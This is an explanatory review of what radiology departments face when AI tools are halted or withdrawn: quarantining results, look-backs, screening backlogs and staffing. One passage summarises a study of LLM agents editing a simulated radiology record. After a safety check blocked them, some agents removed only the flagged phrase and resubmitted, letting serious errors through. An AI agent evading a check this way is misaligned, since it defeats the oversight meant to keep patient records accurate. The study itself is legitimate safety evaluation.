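IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a specification still in trial use, addresses the problem more directly. It gives a person or a machine a standard way to record that a single AI result is rejected, so that only relevant results go out with the report, but it does not define the assessment process itself. AIRA reuses the reason "Rejected for Quality Reasons", and under the older scheme a hospital can configure its PACS to keep returning items rejected for that reason. The PACS does not return items rejected for patient safety.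 A hospital that wants to use rejection notes for quarantine should therefore choose the safety reason, or at least find out how its PACS treats the quality reason.

### Where quarantine leaks

The most serious risk is that unreviewed AI results reach doctors outside radiology. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, note that most PACS allow only one-way transfer of AI results, and that referring clinicians with access to the PACS may misread results they aren't trained to evaluate. The researchers want radiologists to be able to modify a result before it is published. Kammerer (2025), in slides for an IHE event, contrasts one hospital where referring doctors may have access to unassessed AI results with another that distributes only signed-off results.

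The Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance wants AI results on the PACS before reporting starts, while the American College of Radiology advises against communicating or permanently storing AI outputs unless a qualified reader has incorporated them into the normal report. If the PACS shows everything to everyone, a department that follows the British draft exposes referring doctors to unchecked results, and halting the AI cannot undo what they have already seen. The two positions are compatible if only the reporting radiologist can see AI results until the report is signed, but this restriction has to be in place before a fault occurs.

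A workstation or web viewer may also keep a cached copy of an image after the PACS has hidden it. In Joseph's example, a marked image could remain in the cache for up to a day. An emergency doctor who opened a scan at 1:50 may still have it on the screen at 2:10. Clearing caches and closing open sessions deals with most of this, but neither removes the copy on a disc that a patient has taken home.

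The College warns in its draft that trainees cannot "unsee" AI marks embedded in an image, which may anchor their judgement, and experienced readers may be affected too. A radiologist who has seen an AI result showing no bleed, and then learns that the software was missing bleeds, is poorly placed to read the scan afresh, so a colleague who has not seen the result would be better. At night there may be no colleague available, so the radiologist should reread the scan at once and ask for a second reading in the morning.

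### Results that arrive after the report

The College's draft treats it as rare for a scan to be reported before the AI analysis arrives. When this happens, the radiologist may want to review the images and amend the report, while guarding against anchoring. This is no longer rare during a halt, because people report scans while the platform is down and the platform may send its results when it recovers.

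Late results can also come in bulk. Over 60 days, the Pennsylvania system analyzed 991 scans but delivered only 784 results to the PACS and the reporting software. Network errors stopped the other 207, and the failures came in batches. The hospital chose liver fat as the system's task partly because radiologists did not depend on the result. With a tool for head bleeds, 207 undelivered results would be more serious, and so would their sudden arrival after a repair. Staff therefore need to check the platform's store of unsent results as well as the PACS.

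How to use a late result depends on why the software stopped. If the department doubts the results, it should hold them and leave signed reports unchanged until the look-back. If a server crashed, a late flag on a scan that a radiologist reported as clear is a good reason to look again. No one should change a report, least of all remove a finding, because a late result has no flag. Any correction should go in an addendum that gives the time the AI result arrived. Otherwise, a later reader may think the radiologist had the result and ignored it.

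### Checks before an output is filed

A permanent gate between the AI and the patient's record would make quarantine much easier, since staff could set it to hold everything. *ClinGuard* (2026) is a proof of concept for such a gate. It checks each action an AI system proposes against the hospital's current policies and records why the action was approved or blocked. The paper does not claim any benefit to safety or workload, but such a log would give a look-back lead a list of what the software did and when.

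In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how well checks like these catch errors. They tested six AI agents, large language models that can operate other software, in a simulated radiology records system with invented patients. The agents prepared material for cancer meetings, updated the status of follow-up recommendations and recorded whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding. In about half of the test cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

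With ordinary access permissions only, 19.4% of the attempts led to at least one serious error in the record. Adding fixed rules, such as checking that a cited report existed and was current, lowered this to 16.7%, though the difference could have been chance. Adding a second language model to review whatever passed the rules lowered it to 13.2%. About two-thirds of the blocks in this strictest arrangement were unnecessary. And in 24% of the attempts where a block was justified, a serious error still got through, for instance because the agent removed only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

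These figures come from synthetic German text, and the comparison across all six agents was exploratory, so they do not predict error rates in a hospital. The pattern is still believable, because a rule can check whether a report belongs to the right patient but not whether a plausible statement in it is true. Checks before filing can reduce the number of bad outputs and make them easier to trace, but they can miss a silent failure in image analysis, which produces plausible false statements that are correctly formatted and attached to the right scan.

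### How many patients quarantine reaches

Some invented volumes show how the states compare in size. A department scans 240 patients a day, one every six minutes on average. The number of scans in any stage is then

scans in the stage = minutes each scan spends there ÷ 6

The Pennsylvania system took an average of 2.8 minutes to deliver a result after the first image arrived, and about half of that time was spent transferring the scan. At that speed, about half a scan is in process at any moment, on average. If every scan took 46.5 minutes, the longest time recorded for that system, about eight would be in process. If scans then wait six hours for a radiologist, about 60 results are pending when the halt begins.

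Now suppose the fault began seven days earlier. The software has handled 7 × 240 = 1,680 scans since then. If 5% of the patients have the condition, that is 84 people. A 20-percentage-point fall in sensitivity means the AI missed about 17 more of them than it would have before the fault, though radiologists may have caught some of these themselves.

Quarantine affects only the 60 pending scans, less than 4% of the total. On average, these include fewer than one of the 17 extra misses. The other 16 or so are among the 1,620 patients who already have a report, and hiding AI results now does not help those patients. If a department announces that it has quarantined all outputs, it may sound as though it has dealt with the fault, even though the 1,620 reported cases still need a look-back.

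Shorter waits make the imbalance worse. If radiologists read each scan within an hour, only ten results are pending. Quarantine matters most when the hospital discovers the fault within hours, or when results wait a long time for a human decision, as they can in screening.

### Should true alarms wait too?

One objection to quarantine is that it hides correct warnings along with wrong ones. If the software correctly flagged a patient's bleed ten minutes before the halt, that patient could lose their priority in the queue.

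If the fault causes the software to miss findings, the objection is right. Suppose sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70% and specificity is still 95%. About 42% of flags are now correct, down from about 49% before the fault. The flags have lost little of their value, but the absence of a flag is less reassuring. Among the 60 pending scans, three patients are ill. The software has flagged two of them and missed one, and has also flagged three healthy patients.

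The department has to read about ten scans an hour to keep up, so it can read the five flagged scans in half an hour. Reading them first delays other patients by at most half an hour. If staff delete the flags and read in order of arrival, the two patients with correct flags wait another three hours on average. It makes sense to read the five first, with the AI's marks hidden so that they don't influence the radiologist. The flags should only move scans up the queue. One ill patient is among the 55 without a flag, so staff need to sort those scans using the requests and phone calls, as they would without the AI.

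Other faults should be handled differently. After the mammography upgrade that tripled the AI's recall rate, a flag was only weak evidence that a patient was ill, and holding those flags for a few days would have done little harm. If the software has attached results to the wrong patients, a flag still suggests that someone in the batch is ill but doesn't identify the patient, so radiologists should read the whole batch promptly.

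Overnight, there may be nobody who knows which kind of fault it is. Reading flagged scans early is still a reasonable default for emergencies when only a few scans are flagged, because discarding a correct flag could delay a patient's care by several hours, while following a wrong one only means reading one scan out of turn.

### Ordering a look-back

The look-back lead must first decide how far back to go. The obvious starting point is the last change to the AI, the scanner or the image-processing software. UK regulations require providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, but according to the College's monitoring guidance, the inventory only has to give the year the current version was installed. A department that wants to find a seven-day window needs to log the exact date and time of every change. If the records don't show how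 far back to go, the lead can work backwards from the halt, a day at a time, until the errors stop.

The lead then lists the patients to review, and delivery logs save a great deal of work. At Pennsylvania, a search of the reporting database found 3,178 scans that might have been eligible over the 60 days. Only 2,697 reached the AI server, which rejected 1,706 for technical reasons and analysed 991. Only 784 results arrived, so about three-quarters of the patients on the first list had no AI result that could have misled anyone. Without the logs, the lead would have to review every patient on that list.

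For missed findings, the order of review should depend mainly on whether a person searched the whole image. Patients whose scans the AI cleared with no human reading come first, and a radiologist needs to read every one of those scans. Patients for whom the AI replaced one of two readers, or whose radiologist looked mainly at the areas the software had marked, come second. Patients whose scans a radiologist read in full can come last. Within each group, the lead should start where a missed diagnosis would do harm soonest and treatment could still help. For example, when checking for missed head bleeds, a patient on blood thinners who went home yesterday comes before one still under observation on a ward.

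Other kinds of fault need a different order of review. If the AI gave repeated false alarms, the urgent patients are those awaiting a biopsy, an operation or a new drug. If its measurements were faulty, they are those whose nodule or vessel was close to the size at which treatment changes.

Computers can help with the sorting. The College's audit method searches reports for a condition, matches them with the AI's findings and sends disagreements to an expert. However, it is designed for routine monitoring, and in a look-back it can't identify patients whose condition both the AI and the radiologist missed, because it counts a case as a true negative whenever the AI and the report agree that the condition is absent.

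In the example, the AI left 1,486 of the 1,620 reported scans unflagged, and 24 of those patients were ill. Suppose radiologists caught 19 of them unaided. Matching finds those 19 quickly, and they help show how bad the fault was, although most of these patients have already had the right diagnosis. The other five are among the 1,467 scans that both the AI and the radiologist judged clear. Rereading them all at ten minutes each would take about 245 hours.

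A quicker first pass is to run the last sound version of the software on the 1,467 scans. If it still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it will flag about 78 scans, including those of four or five of the missed patients, and a radiologist can read them in 13 hours. That estimate is optimistic, since findings that a radiologist missed may be hard for any software to detect. The approach also fails if the fault came from a change in the scanner, because the older version would have trouble with the same images. In that case, people have to read the scans, or the department has to find different software that works on them.

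A radiologist can check the 1,389 scans left after the first pass by reading a random sample of them. If *n* randomly chosen scans contain no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 scans and no misses, the limit is 1.5%, or about 21 missed patients among the 1,389. A department might accept this for a slow-growing condition that will show up again at the next scan, but it would have to read more scans for brain bleeds.

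*AI Morbidity and Mortality* recommends keeping a record for each patient harmed or nearly harmed, including the AI's output, the output that would have been safe, what the clinician did, the outcome and how the problem was found. British departments can report such incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme, and the College tells them to do so without relying on the supplier. The College also keeps a registry of the AI tools that hospitals use, which the look-back lead can use to find other hospitals with the same product, where the faulty version may still be running.

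## Can the staff absorb the returned work?

Usually the same few radiologists have to reread old scans for a look-back and read new ones without AI. A written fallback mode doesn't give them more time for this work. A department that bought AI to save hours has probably put those hours to other uses by the time the software stops.

### Where the saved time goes

Jessie Gommers led the final analysis of a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In remarks reprinted by AJMC, a US health-policy journal, she said that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. That is a sensible use of the time, but once a radiologist's Tuesday reading session has become a biopsy clinic, patients have appointments then, and the radiologist isn't free to go back to reading when the AI stops.

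A department can come to depend on an AI tool without planning to or cutting any posts, because growing demand can fill the capacity the tool frees. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report*, UK demand for complex imaging rose by 9% between 2024 and 2025, while the workforce grew by 4.3%. That is about 4.5% more complex imaging per radiologist in a year. If a tool allowed each radiologist to report 10% more scans, growth at that rate would fill the extra capacity in a little over two years.

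Departments may also end up with fewer readers than they planned. In the census, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before. A manager who can't replace a departing radiologist has a reason to let the AI cover the gap.

Only one department in five told the College that AI had reduced its workload. Perhaps the software saves little time, in which case a halt would return little work, or perhaps it saves a good deal and new work has taken up that time. The census figure doesn't show which, so a department has to measure its own reading times with and without the AI before it can plan for a halt.

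### What two weeks without AI leaves behind

Two short formulas give the size of the problem:

backlog = (work arriving per week − work done per week) × weeks halted

clearing time = backlog ÷ spare capacity per week after the restart

Breast screening is a good test case because the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial counted the readings. About 106,000 women in southwest Sweden took part. For half of them, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7%. For the other half, two radiologists read every examination without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44.2%. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen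 reading versus standard double reading...* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, reports a reduction of 44.3%.

Other programmes save a smaller share of readings with AI, so a smaller share comes back when it stops. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a reduction of 33.5% in Denmark.

Suppose a unit screens 1,000 women a week, slightly fewer than the Swedish trial did. Double reading takes 2,000 reads. With a reduction of about 44%, the unit needs about 1,115. It has staff for 1,200, which leaves 85 spare reads a week. (The example leaves out the consensus meetings at which radiologists discuss difficult cases. In MASAI, these were about as common with AI as without.)

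The AI then stops for two weeks, and the unit goes back to double reading:

- backlog = (2,000 − 1,200) × 2 = 1,600 reads
- clearing time = 1,600 ÷ 85 = about 19 weeks

If the staff finish one examination before starting the next, the 1,600 reads belong to 800 women whose mammograms nobody has looked at. Once the AI is back, it can share this work. The 800 examinations then need about 890 reads, at 1.115 per woman, which takes ten and a half weeks. A unit that suspended its AI over wrong results can use it on the backlog only after someone has shown that the restored version is sound. A unit that has withdrawn its AI for good has no spare capacity, and its backlog grows by 800 reads every week until it finds more readers or invites fewer women.

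A small change in staffing makes a large difference to the clearing time:

| Reads the staff can do each week | Backlog after two weeks | Spare reads each week after the restart | Weeks to clear by double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 1,700 | 35 | 49 |
| 1,200 | 1,600 | 85 | 19 |
| 1,300 | 1,400 | 185 | 8 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 385 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 885 | 0 |

The backlog changes little between the top row and the third, but the time needed to clear it falls from almost a year to two months. Cutting the last few spare reads from a rota saves very little and removes most of the unit's ability to clear a backlog.

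The unit takes 19 weeks to catch up, but no woman has to wait that long. If staff always read the oldest examination first, a woman screened on the last day of the halt has 1,600 reads ahead of her. At 1,200 reads a week, that adds about nine days to her wait, and the delay shrinks for women screened after her. If the unit keeps up with new examinations and works through the backlog only in its spare time, the last woman in the backlog waits the full 19 weeks. Reading the oldest first is the better rule, with exceptions for women who have reported a lump or another symptom.

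Hernström and colleagues report that software failures in the Swedish trial left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, about four a week, and that radiologists read these in the standard way. But the same radiologists were double-reading examinations for the other half of the women, so standard reading was already part of their normal day. Radiologists in a programme that has relied on AI for three years won't have that regular practice.

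### Counting the backlog in hours

Lång and colleagues estimated the time the AI saved rather than measuring it. Assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, they put the saving at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, had recorded timings from the Norwegian programme. The median reading time was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds across about 438,000 readings, but they used one minute per reading in their calculations because some of the work falls outside the recorded time.

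At one minute a read, the 1,600 reads would take one radiologist about 27 hours, or four working days. At the Swedish rate they would take 32 hours. The unit needs 19 weeks to clear the backlog only because its spare capacity is 85 minutes a week. Four radiologists could clear it by each giving up one day.

Most breast radiologists have other work they could give up. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. If AI replaced one of the two readers everywhere, a halt would return half of that, or 4.5% of their time. But the share varies between centres. Screen-reading takes 5% of the time at one centre with ten radiologist posts and 21% at another with two, where a halt would return about a tenth of the radiologists' work.

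It also matters which work they give up. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious comes back for a recall appointment, which takes about an hour of a radiologist's time in Norway. Cancelling 27 recall appointments would free enough time to clear the backlog of 800 unread examinations. In 2024 the Norwegian programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%, so about one recalled woman in five had cancer. Cancelling 27 appointments would delay the diagnosis of about five women with cancer. At the same rates, the backlog also includes about five women with cancer. The unit would only shift the delay to women who already know that something may be wrong. It would do better to take the hours from meetings, audits or routine follow-up.

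### When each report takes longer

Losing a drafting tool slows every report, even if the number of scans stays the same. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, could finish an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds with voice dictation. After the hospital group introduced software that drafts reports, he needed about 45 seconds to check and correct one. At those speeds he could complete 80 reports an hour with the software and 48 without it, so losing it would cut his output by 40%.

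This is one person's account. The 75 seconds was his fastest time, so his usual pace before AI was presumably slower. Using that figure also assumes that he could return to his old pace immediately after months of checking drafts.

The backlog formula also works for a single shift. Suppose 60 X-rays an hour reach a radiologist who works at these speeds, and the software fails for four hours. The queue grows by 12 an hour to 48. When the software returns, the radiologist can report 20 more X-rays an hour than arrive, and clears the queue in less than two and a half hours.

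Now suppose the hospital has used the faster reporting to take on more patients, and 75 X-rays arrive each hour. The same software failure leaves 108 waiting. The radiologist can read only five extra an hour, so clearing the queue takes almost 22 hours of work, well into the next radiologists' shifts.

Asking people to work faster is unlikely to close such a gap. Abboud described feeling guilty about getting up to use the toilet while hundreds of patients waited for results.

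### When the queue loses its order

Halting triage AI changes the order of the queue but adds no reads, so the department has no backlog to clear after the restart. But by then, a patient with a bleed may already have come to harm.

In a 2018 study by Arbabshirani and colleagues, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19 for head scans that doctors had ordered as routine and the software had flagged. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) included it among the 16 studies in their *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*. They judged 15 of the 16 to have a high risk of bias, and criticized the few studies of AI in clinical use for not exploring its full effects on patients and staff.

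A later study suggests that emergency patients gain much less. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View* *Delay*, looked at 8,723 head CTs at a Chicago teaching hospital and measured how long each waited before a radiologist opened it. These are the median waits in minutes:

| Where the patient was | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
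| Emergency department | 16 | 14 |
| Hospital ward | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatient clinic | 326 | 35 |

The two-minute difference for emergency patients could easily be chance. Ginat attributes the small difference to radiologists already reading emergency scans quickly. On the wards, the mean wait was 38 minutes shorter for flagged scans, although the median was the same. The large gain was for outpatients, whose scans normally wait behind everyone else's.

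Ginat compared flagged and unflagged scans from different patients in the same months. Some of the flagged outpatient scans might have moved to the front of the queue anyway because a radiographer had seen the bleed and phoned. The delay caused by a halt is therefore probably smaller than the 291-minute difference between the two outpatient medians. The emergency medians combine quiet and busy hours. The difference for emergency cases was greatest in the late evening and early night and around late morning, especially at weekends, so a halt at those times might do more harm than the medians suggest.

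The hospital also had so few outpatient scans that a fallback would probably have taken little extra work. The study lasted about ten months and included 418 scans recorded as outpatient, or roughly two per working day. The software flagged 39 of them, about one a week. During a halt, the hospital could have asked its radiologists to open every outpatient head scan within half an hour. This would have replaced most of what the software did for these patients and caught some of the bleeds that it misses.

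Losing the triage order delays urgent scans more when reporting is also slow, because the queue is longer. If each scan takes ten minutes to report, a scan showing a bleed in a randomly ordered queue of 60 waits just over five hours for its report on average, compared with 65 minutes in a queue of twelve. If a hospital's triage and drafting tools run on the same platform, they may fail together, and the queue then grows at the same time as it loses its order.

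### Finding the missing hours

**Reserve staff.** Patients lose least if the department already has people who can take over. These can be ordinary staff rather than a spare radiologist, provided that they have several hours a week of work that can wait, such as audit, and still read often enough to stay in practice. In the screening example, 100 more reads a week would take one radiologist less than two hours and cut the time to clear the backlog from 19 weeks to eight.

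Few UK departments have even that. The Royal College of Radiologists' census puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%. *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, a summary of the census, equates this to more than 2,300 full-time posts and reports a forecast of 40% by 2030. The shortage is worst where a halt would be hardest to manage. In England, small acute hospitals have the largest gaps, according to the College's *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026). In Wales, Mansfield's *Cancer and scan delays worsening as staff shortages hit Welsh NHS* gives a shortfall of 42% in the north and west and 22% in the south. Taking the reserve out of teaching time would also reduce training, which 83% of clinical directors already worry is being harmed by shortages.

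The Swedish results come from an unusually well-staffed country. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* cites a European average of 127 radiologists per million people, ranging from 51 in Bulgaria to 270 in Sweden. Countries with fewer radiologists have more reason to adopt AI, but they also have fewer people to take the work back if the AI is halted.

**Outside reporting.** A remote reporting company can add capacity within days if the hospital already has a contract, an image link and agreed prices. The medical director of the North Wales health board credits an outside company with shorter waits for scans and results, according to The News International's *UK cancer patients ‘deteriorating’ due to staff shortages, radiologists warn*. In 2025, UK hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing, extra paid sessions and temporary doctors, enough to pay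 for more than 3,000 consultants, according to the College. The cost of outsourcing has doubled since 2021, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

Outside reporting would be least dependable in a large failure. Reporting companies hire from the same pool of radiologists as hospitals do. If forty hospitals use one AI product and its supplier suspends it, they may all call the same few companies at once. A company may also use that product itself, so the hospital should ask about this before it signs a contract. It should also pay for a guaranteed number of readings rather than a place in the queue. The main risk for patients is that the outside radiologist can't see their earlier scans or easily speak to their doctor.

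**Postponing routine work** costs the hospital almost nothing at first, but it can delay a cancer diagnosis. A scan is called routine because of what the referring doctor expected, and some routine scans show cancer. In the census, 80% of clinical directors said they had seen patients get worse because of delays caused by radiology shortages. The directors run the departments, so their opinion matters, but the survey doesn't count the patients or measure how much the delays harmed them. Departments also have little room to postpone more. Stephen Harden, the College's president, writes in *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing while cancer patients are stuck waiting* that almost a million scan results took more than a month in the past year. A department can reasonably put off the annual scan of a cyst that hasn't changed for five years, but it should not postpone a scan to find out whether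 chemotherapy is working.

In breast screening, the unit can avoid a backlog by temporarily having one radiologist read each examination. Over the two weeks, the 2,000 women need 2,000 readings, and the staff can do 2,400. They can use the other 400 for second readings of the most doubtful cases, which leaves 1,600 women with one reading.

Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, single reading would miss 0.7 more cancers among 1,600 women, or about two more in every three such halts. A woman whose cancer was missed might not learn of it until she had symptoms or came for her next screening. With double reading and a backlog, about five women with cancer would wait up to nine days longer. For a two-week halt, the short delay seems the better choice. After a ten-week halt, the added wait would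 be almost seven weeks, and single reading becomes easier to defend.

The unit can recover part of the loss by running a sound version of the AI on the 1,600 examinations when one returns. If it gives 7% of them the top score, as in Sweden, about 115 need a second reader, which takes less than a week and a half of spare capacity. In the first 80,000 women of the Swedish trial, 85% of the cancers that radiologists found with AI were in that top group. The check may recover less than that figure suggests, because the Swedish readers saw the AI's marks and the first reader of the 1,600 examinations would not have. Some women would also receive an all-clear and then a recall, unless the programme held back the letters.

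Only experienced radiologists should read alone. The Swedish trial required more than two years' experience for single reading even with AI support, so a unit that tries single reading without AI should require at least as much.

Even a unit that can find staff for all 2,000 reads each week can expect to detect fewer cancers than it did with AI. Hernström and colleagues report 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with ordinary double reading, or about three fewer cancers over the two weeks. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), are less clear about what this means for patients. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and double reading 73.8%. But the rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per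 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A programme that has used AI for years should therefore tell its staff to expect fewer detections during a halt, or they may mistake the drop for a fault in their own reading.

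## What happened when AI tools or imaging systems were taken away?

Backlog calculations can predict how a department would cope with a halt, but they need checking against real halts. One of the few detailed accounts comes from a district hospital in south-west London, which stopped using a triage tool for chest X-rays in 2025. A second kind of evidence comes from hospitals that have lost their whole imaging system, for instance in a cyberattack.

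### The chest X-ray tool in south-west London

In England, a patient whose chest X-ray suggests lung cancer should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. The London hospital used AI to find these patients sooner. According to Health Imaging's *AI implementation improves when radiology staff concerns are considered*, the software marked suspicious X-rays, and the radiographer then asked a radiologist, who had to read them within 30 minutes. If the radiologist agreed with the software, the radiographer contacted the CT department, which kept some slots open for these patients, and tried to arrange a scan that day.

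Susan Shelmerdine, a London radiologist, presented the results at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, and Perkins (2026) reports her figures in *Ethical AI in Radiology*. The share of patients who had a CT scan within 72 hours of an abnormal X-ray rose from 19.2% to 46.5%, and the share scanned the same day rose from 4.0% to 22.1%. Patients waited an average of 3.6 days between the X-ray and the CT, down from 6 days.

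The funding then ran out. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, another report of the talk, states that the algorithm had not failed and that patients' results had not got worse.

Nobody appears to have published the same figures for the months after the withdrawal. If they returned to their old levels, then for every 100 patients with an abnormal X-ray, about 27 who would have met the 72-hour target with the software missed it, and the average wait grew by 2.4 days. The loss could be smaller if the hospital kept the 30-minute reading and the CT slots, or larger if radiologists had come to depend on the software.

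### How much did the AI itself contribute?

The London figures compare two periods that differed in more than the use of the software. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, note that the hospital also redesigned much of the pathway, so the faster scans can't be attributed entirely to the AI. This is fairly good news for a hospital giving up such a tool, since it can switch off the software and keep the other changes.

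Woznitza and colleagues ran a trial, LungIMPACT, that comes close to a test of a halt. Five NHS trusts (organisations that run one or more public hospitals) used AI on 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested. On randomly chosen days, the software notified the worklist of suspicious X-rays so that staff could report them first. On the other days, the notifications were off. The two groups were of similar size, and these were the results:

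| | Notifications on | Notifications off |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from X-ray to report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scans on the same day | 88 | 84 |
| CT scans within 72 hours | 241 | 236 |
| Median time to CT, counting scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner with the notifications on, but patients did not get a CT scan any sooner. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days in April 2025, so a patient gains little from a report that arrives half a day earlier.

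A hospital in that position could probably switch off the notifications without delaying lung cancer diagnoses. But the London hospital held CT slots open, so a quicker flag there could lead to a quicker scan. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from the London software.

The trial is also a poor guide to halting the AI completely. Radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the software's marks on the images every day, whether or not the notifications were on. The software marked an abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients later found to have lung cancer. The trial can't show how many of those X-rays the readers would have reported as normal without the marks. Even with the marks, readers reported 53 of the 503 as normal, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the reader and the software both found something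 abnormal.

An earlier study by members of the same team suggests that immediate reporting by radiographers and same-day CT were the parts of the London pathway most worth keeping. In that study, radiographers trained to report X-rays did so immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under routine reporting. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

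Keeping the fast reading without the AI takes more staff time. Suppose a hospital takes 60 chest X-rays a day for GPs and the software flags 15 of them. A radiologist then has to break off from other work 15 times a day. Without the software, someone has to read all 60 as they come in, probably a reporting radiographer working beside the X-ray room. It would take less staff time to let the radiographers who take the X-rays decide which ones need an immediate reading. They will recognise a large tumour, but they may miss a faint nodule that the software would have marked.

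### What the staff said

*Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of staff at the trust two months after the withdrawal. Of 187 people, 40 replied. The survey repeated some questions from three earlier ones, carried out before the software arrived, one month after and seven months after. *Evolution of radiology staff perspectives during artificial intelligence (AI) implementation* (Togher, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports those earlier surveys. Shelmerdine co-wrote both papers, so the surveys and the conference talk aren't independent accounts.

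Staff views on whether AI benefits patients changed little. Before the software arrived, 71.1% of respondents thought patients benefited from AI. The share was 65.5% in the early weeks, 67.9% later and 70% after the withdrawal. Since staff were just as positive before they had used the software, these answers are weak evidence that it helped patients. They do suggest that losing the software did not turn staff against AI.

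After the withdrawal, 35% of people (14 of 40) described AI as a logistical burden, up from 26.4% (14 of 53) in the last survey while it was running. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference. The early figure was higher than either, at 51.7%, which fits Perkins's report that staff complained of delays, false alarms and frustrated patients in the first month.

The written comments are more informative than the percentages. In the 22 comments, staff often said the service had lost something useful or become less efficient. They also mentioned relief, and the emotional strain of dealing with patients whose X-rays the AI had flagged. Radiographers had been explaining suspicious findings to patients and arranging urgent CT scans without extra time to do it. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they were relieved when the hospital switched the software off.

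In this case, the halt reduced the workload of some staff. But the work that radiographers were glad to lose included the calls that got patients a scan the same day. If nobody else took over those calls, losing them caused both the radiographers' relief and the patients' longer waits. A manager who asked only the radiographers might conclude that the withdrawal had gone well.

The radiologists' experience is harder to judge. Shelmerdine told the congress that they had become dependent on the tool, and that some trainees could no longer report confidently without it. But only five of the people who answered the survey reported X-rays as part of their job. Two of them were disappointed to lose the tool, and one admitted they had grown reliant on it. If the talk drew on those replies, the claim about dependence is based on very few people. How confident trainees feel without the tool also may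 not reflect how accurately they read X-rays.

Shelmerdine also spoke of "moral injury", meaning the distress of staff who had spent years working to improve care and then lost the tool because of a budget decision. Some of them may well put less effort into the next tool.

### Withdrawing a tool in stages

Packer and colleagues argue that guidance on AI covers buying, validating, introducing and monitoring it, but gives hospitals little help when funding, contracts or strategy change suddenly. They propose a three-phase protocol of pre-withdrawal assessment, graduated transition and post-withdrawal support. The protocol draws on one trust's experience, so it is a starting point for other hospitals.

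The assessment matters most where the AI came with other changes. In a pathway like London's, the hospital has to decide separately whether to keep the software's flag, the 30-minute reading, the radiographer's call and the reserved CT slots. A budget cut may force it to drop only the flag. The assessment is also the last chance to record how the service performs with the AI, so that someone can later work out what patients have lost.

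In a graduated transition, the hospital might run the software on alternate days, then once a week, and then stop. Staff get used to working without it while they can still compare those days with days when it is on. If the hospital chooses the days at random, as the LungIMPACT team did, it can also compare the results fairly. If the true shares of patients scanned within 72 hours are 46.5% in one group and 19.2% in the other, a standard calculation shows that about 45 patients with abnormal X-rays in each group would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten such patients a week, that takes nine weeks. If the true difference is half as large, it takes about 32 weeks, which is too long for most hospitals that are trying to save money.

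A hospital can phase out software gradually only while it has a working licence, and the London hospital stopped because it had run out of money. A hospital can avoid this problem by writing a phase-out period into the original contract. Shelmerdine similarly asks hospitals to have an exit strategy before they adopt a tool and to maintain human skills while they use it. A gradual transition also suits only a planned withdrawal, since a department that suspends software for giving wrong results can't keep using it every other day.

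Trainees probably need the most support after the withdrawal. A senior radiologist could reread a sample of their X-rays for the first month or two to check whether those who lost confidence also became less accurate. Someone also needs to tell GPs if patients can no longer expect a same-day CT, because a GP who assumes the fast pathway still exists may not chase a missing appointment.

More English hospitals may need such a plan soon. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied a £21 million NHS England programme to introduce chest AI at 66 trusts, 43 of which were using it by June 2025. The trusts belong to regional networks, and each trust has to use the tool its network selects. If a network could no longer pay for its tool, several neighbouring hospitals would lose it at the same time and would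 be badly placed to help one another.

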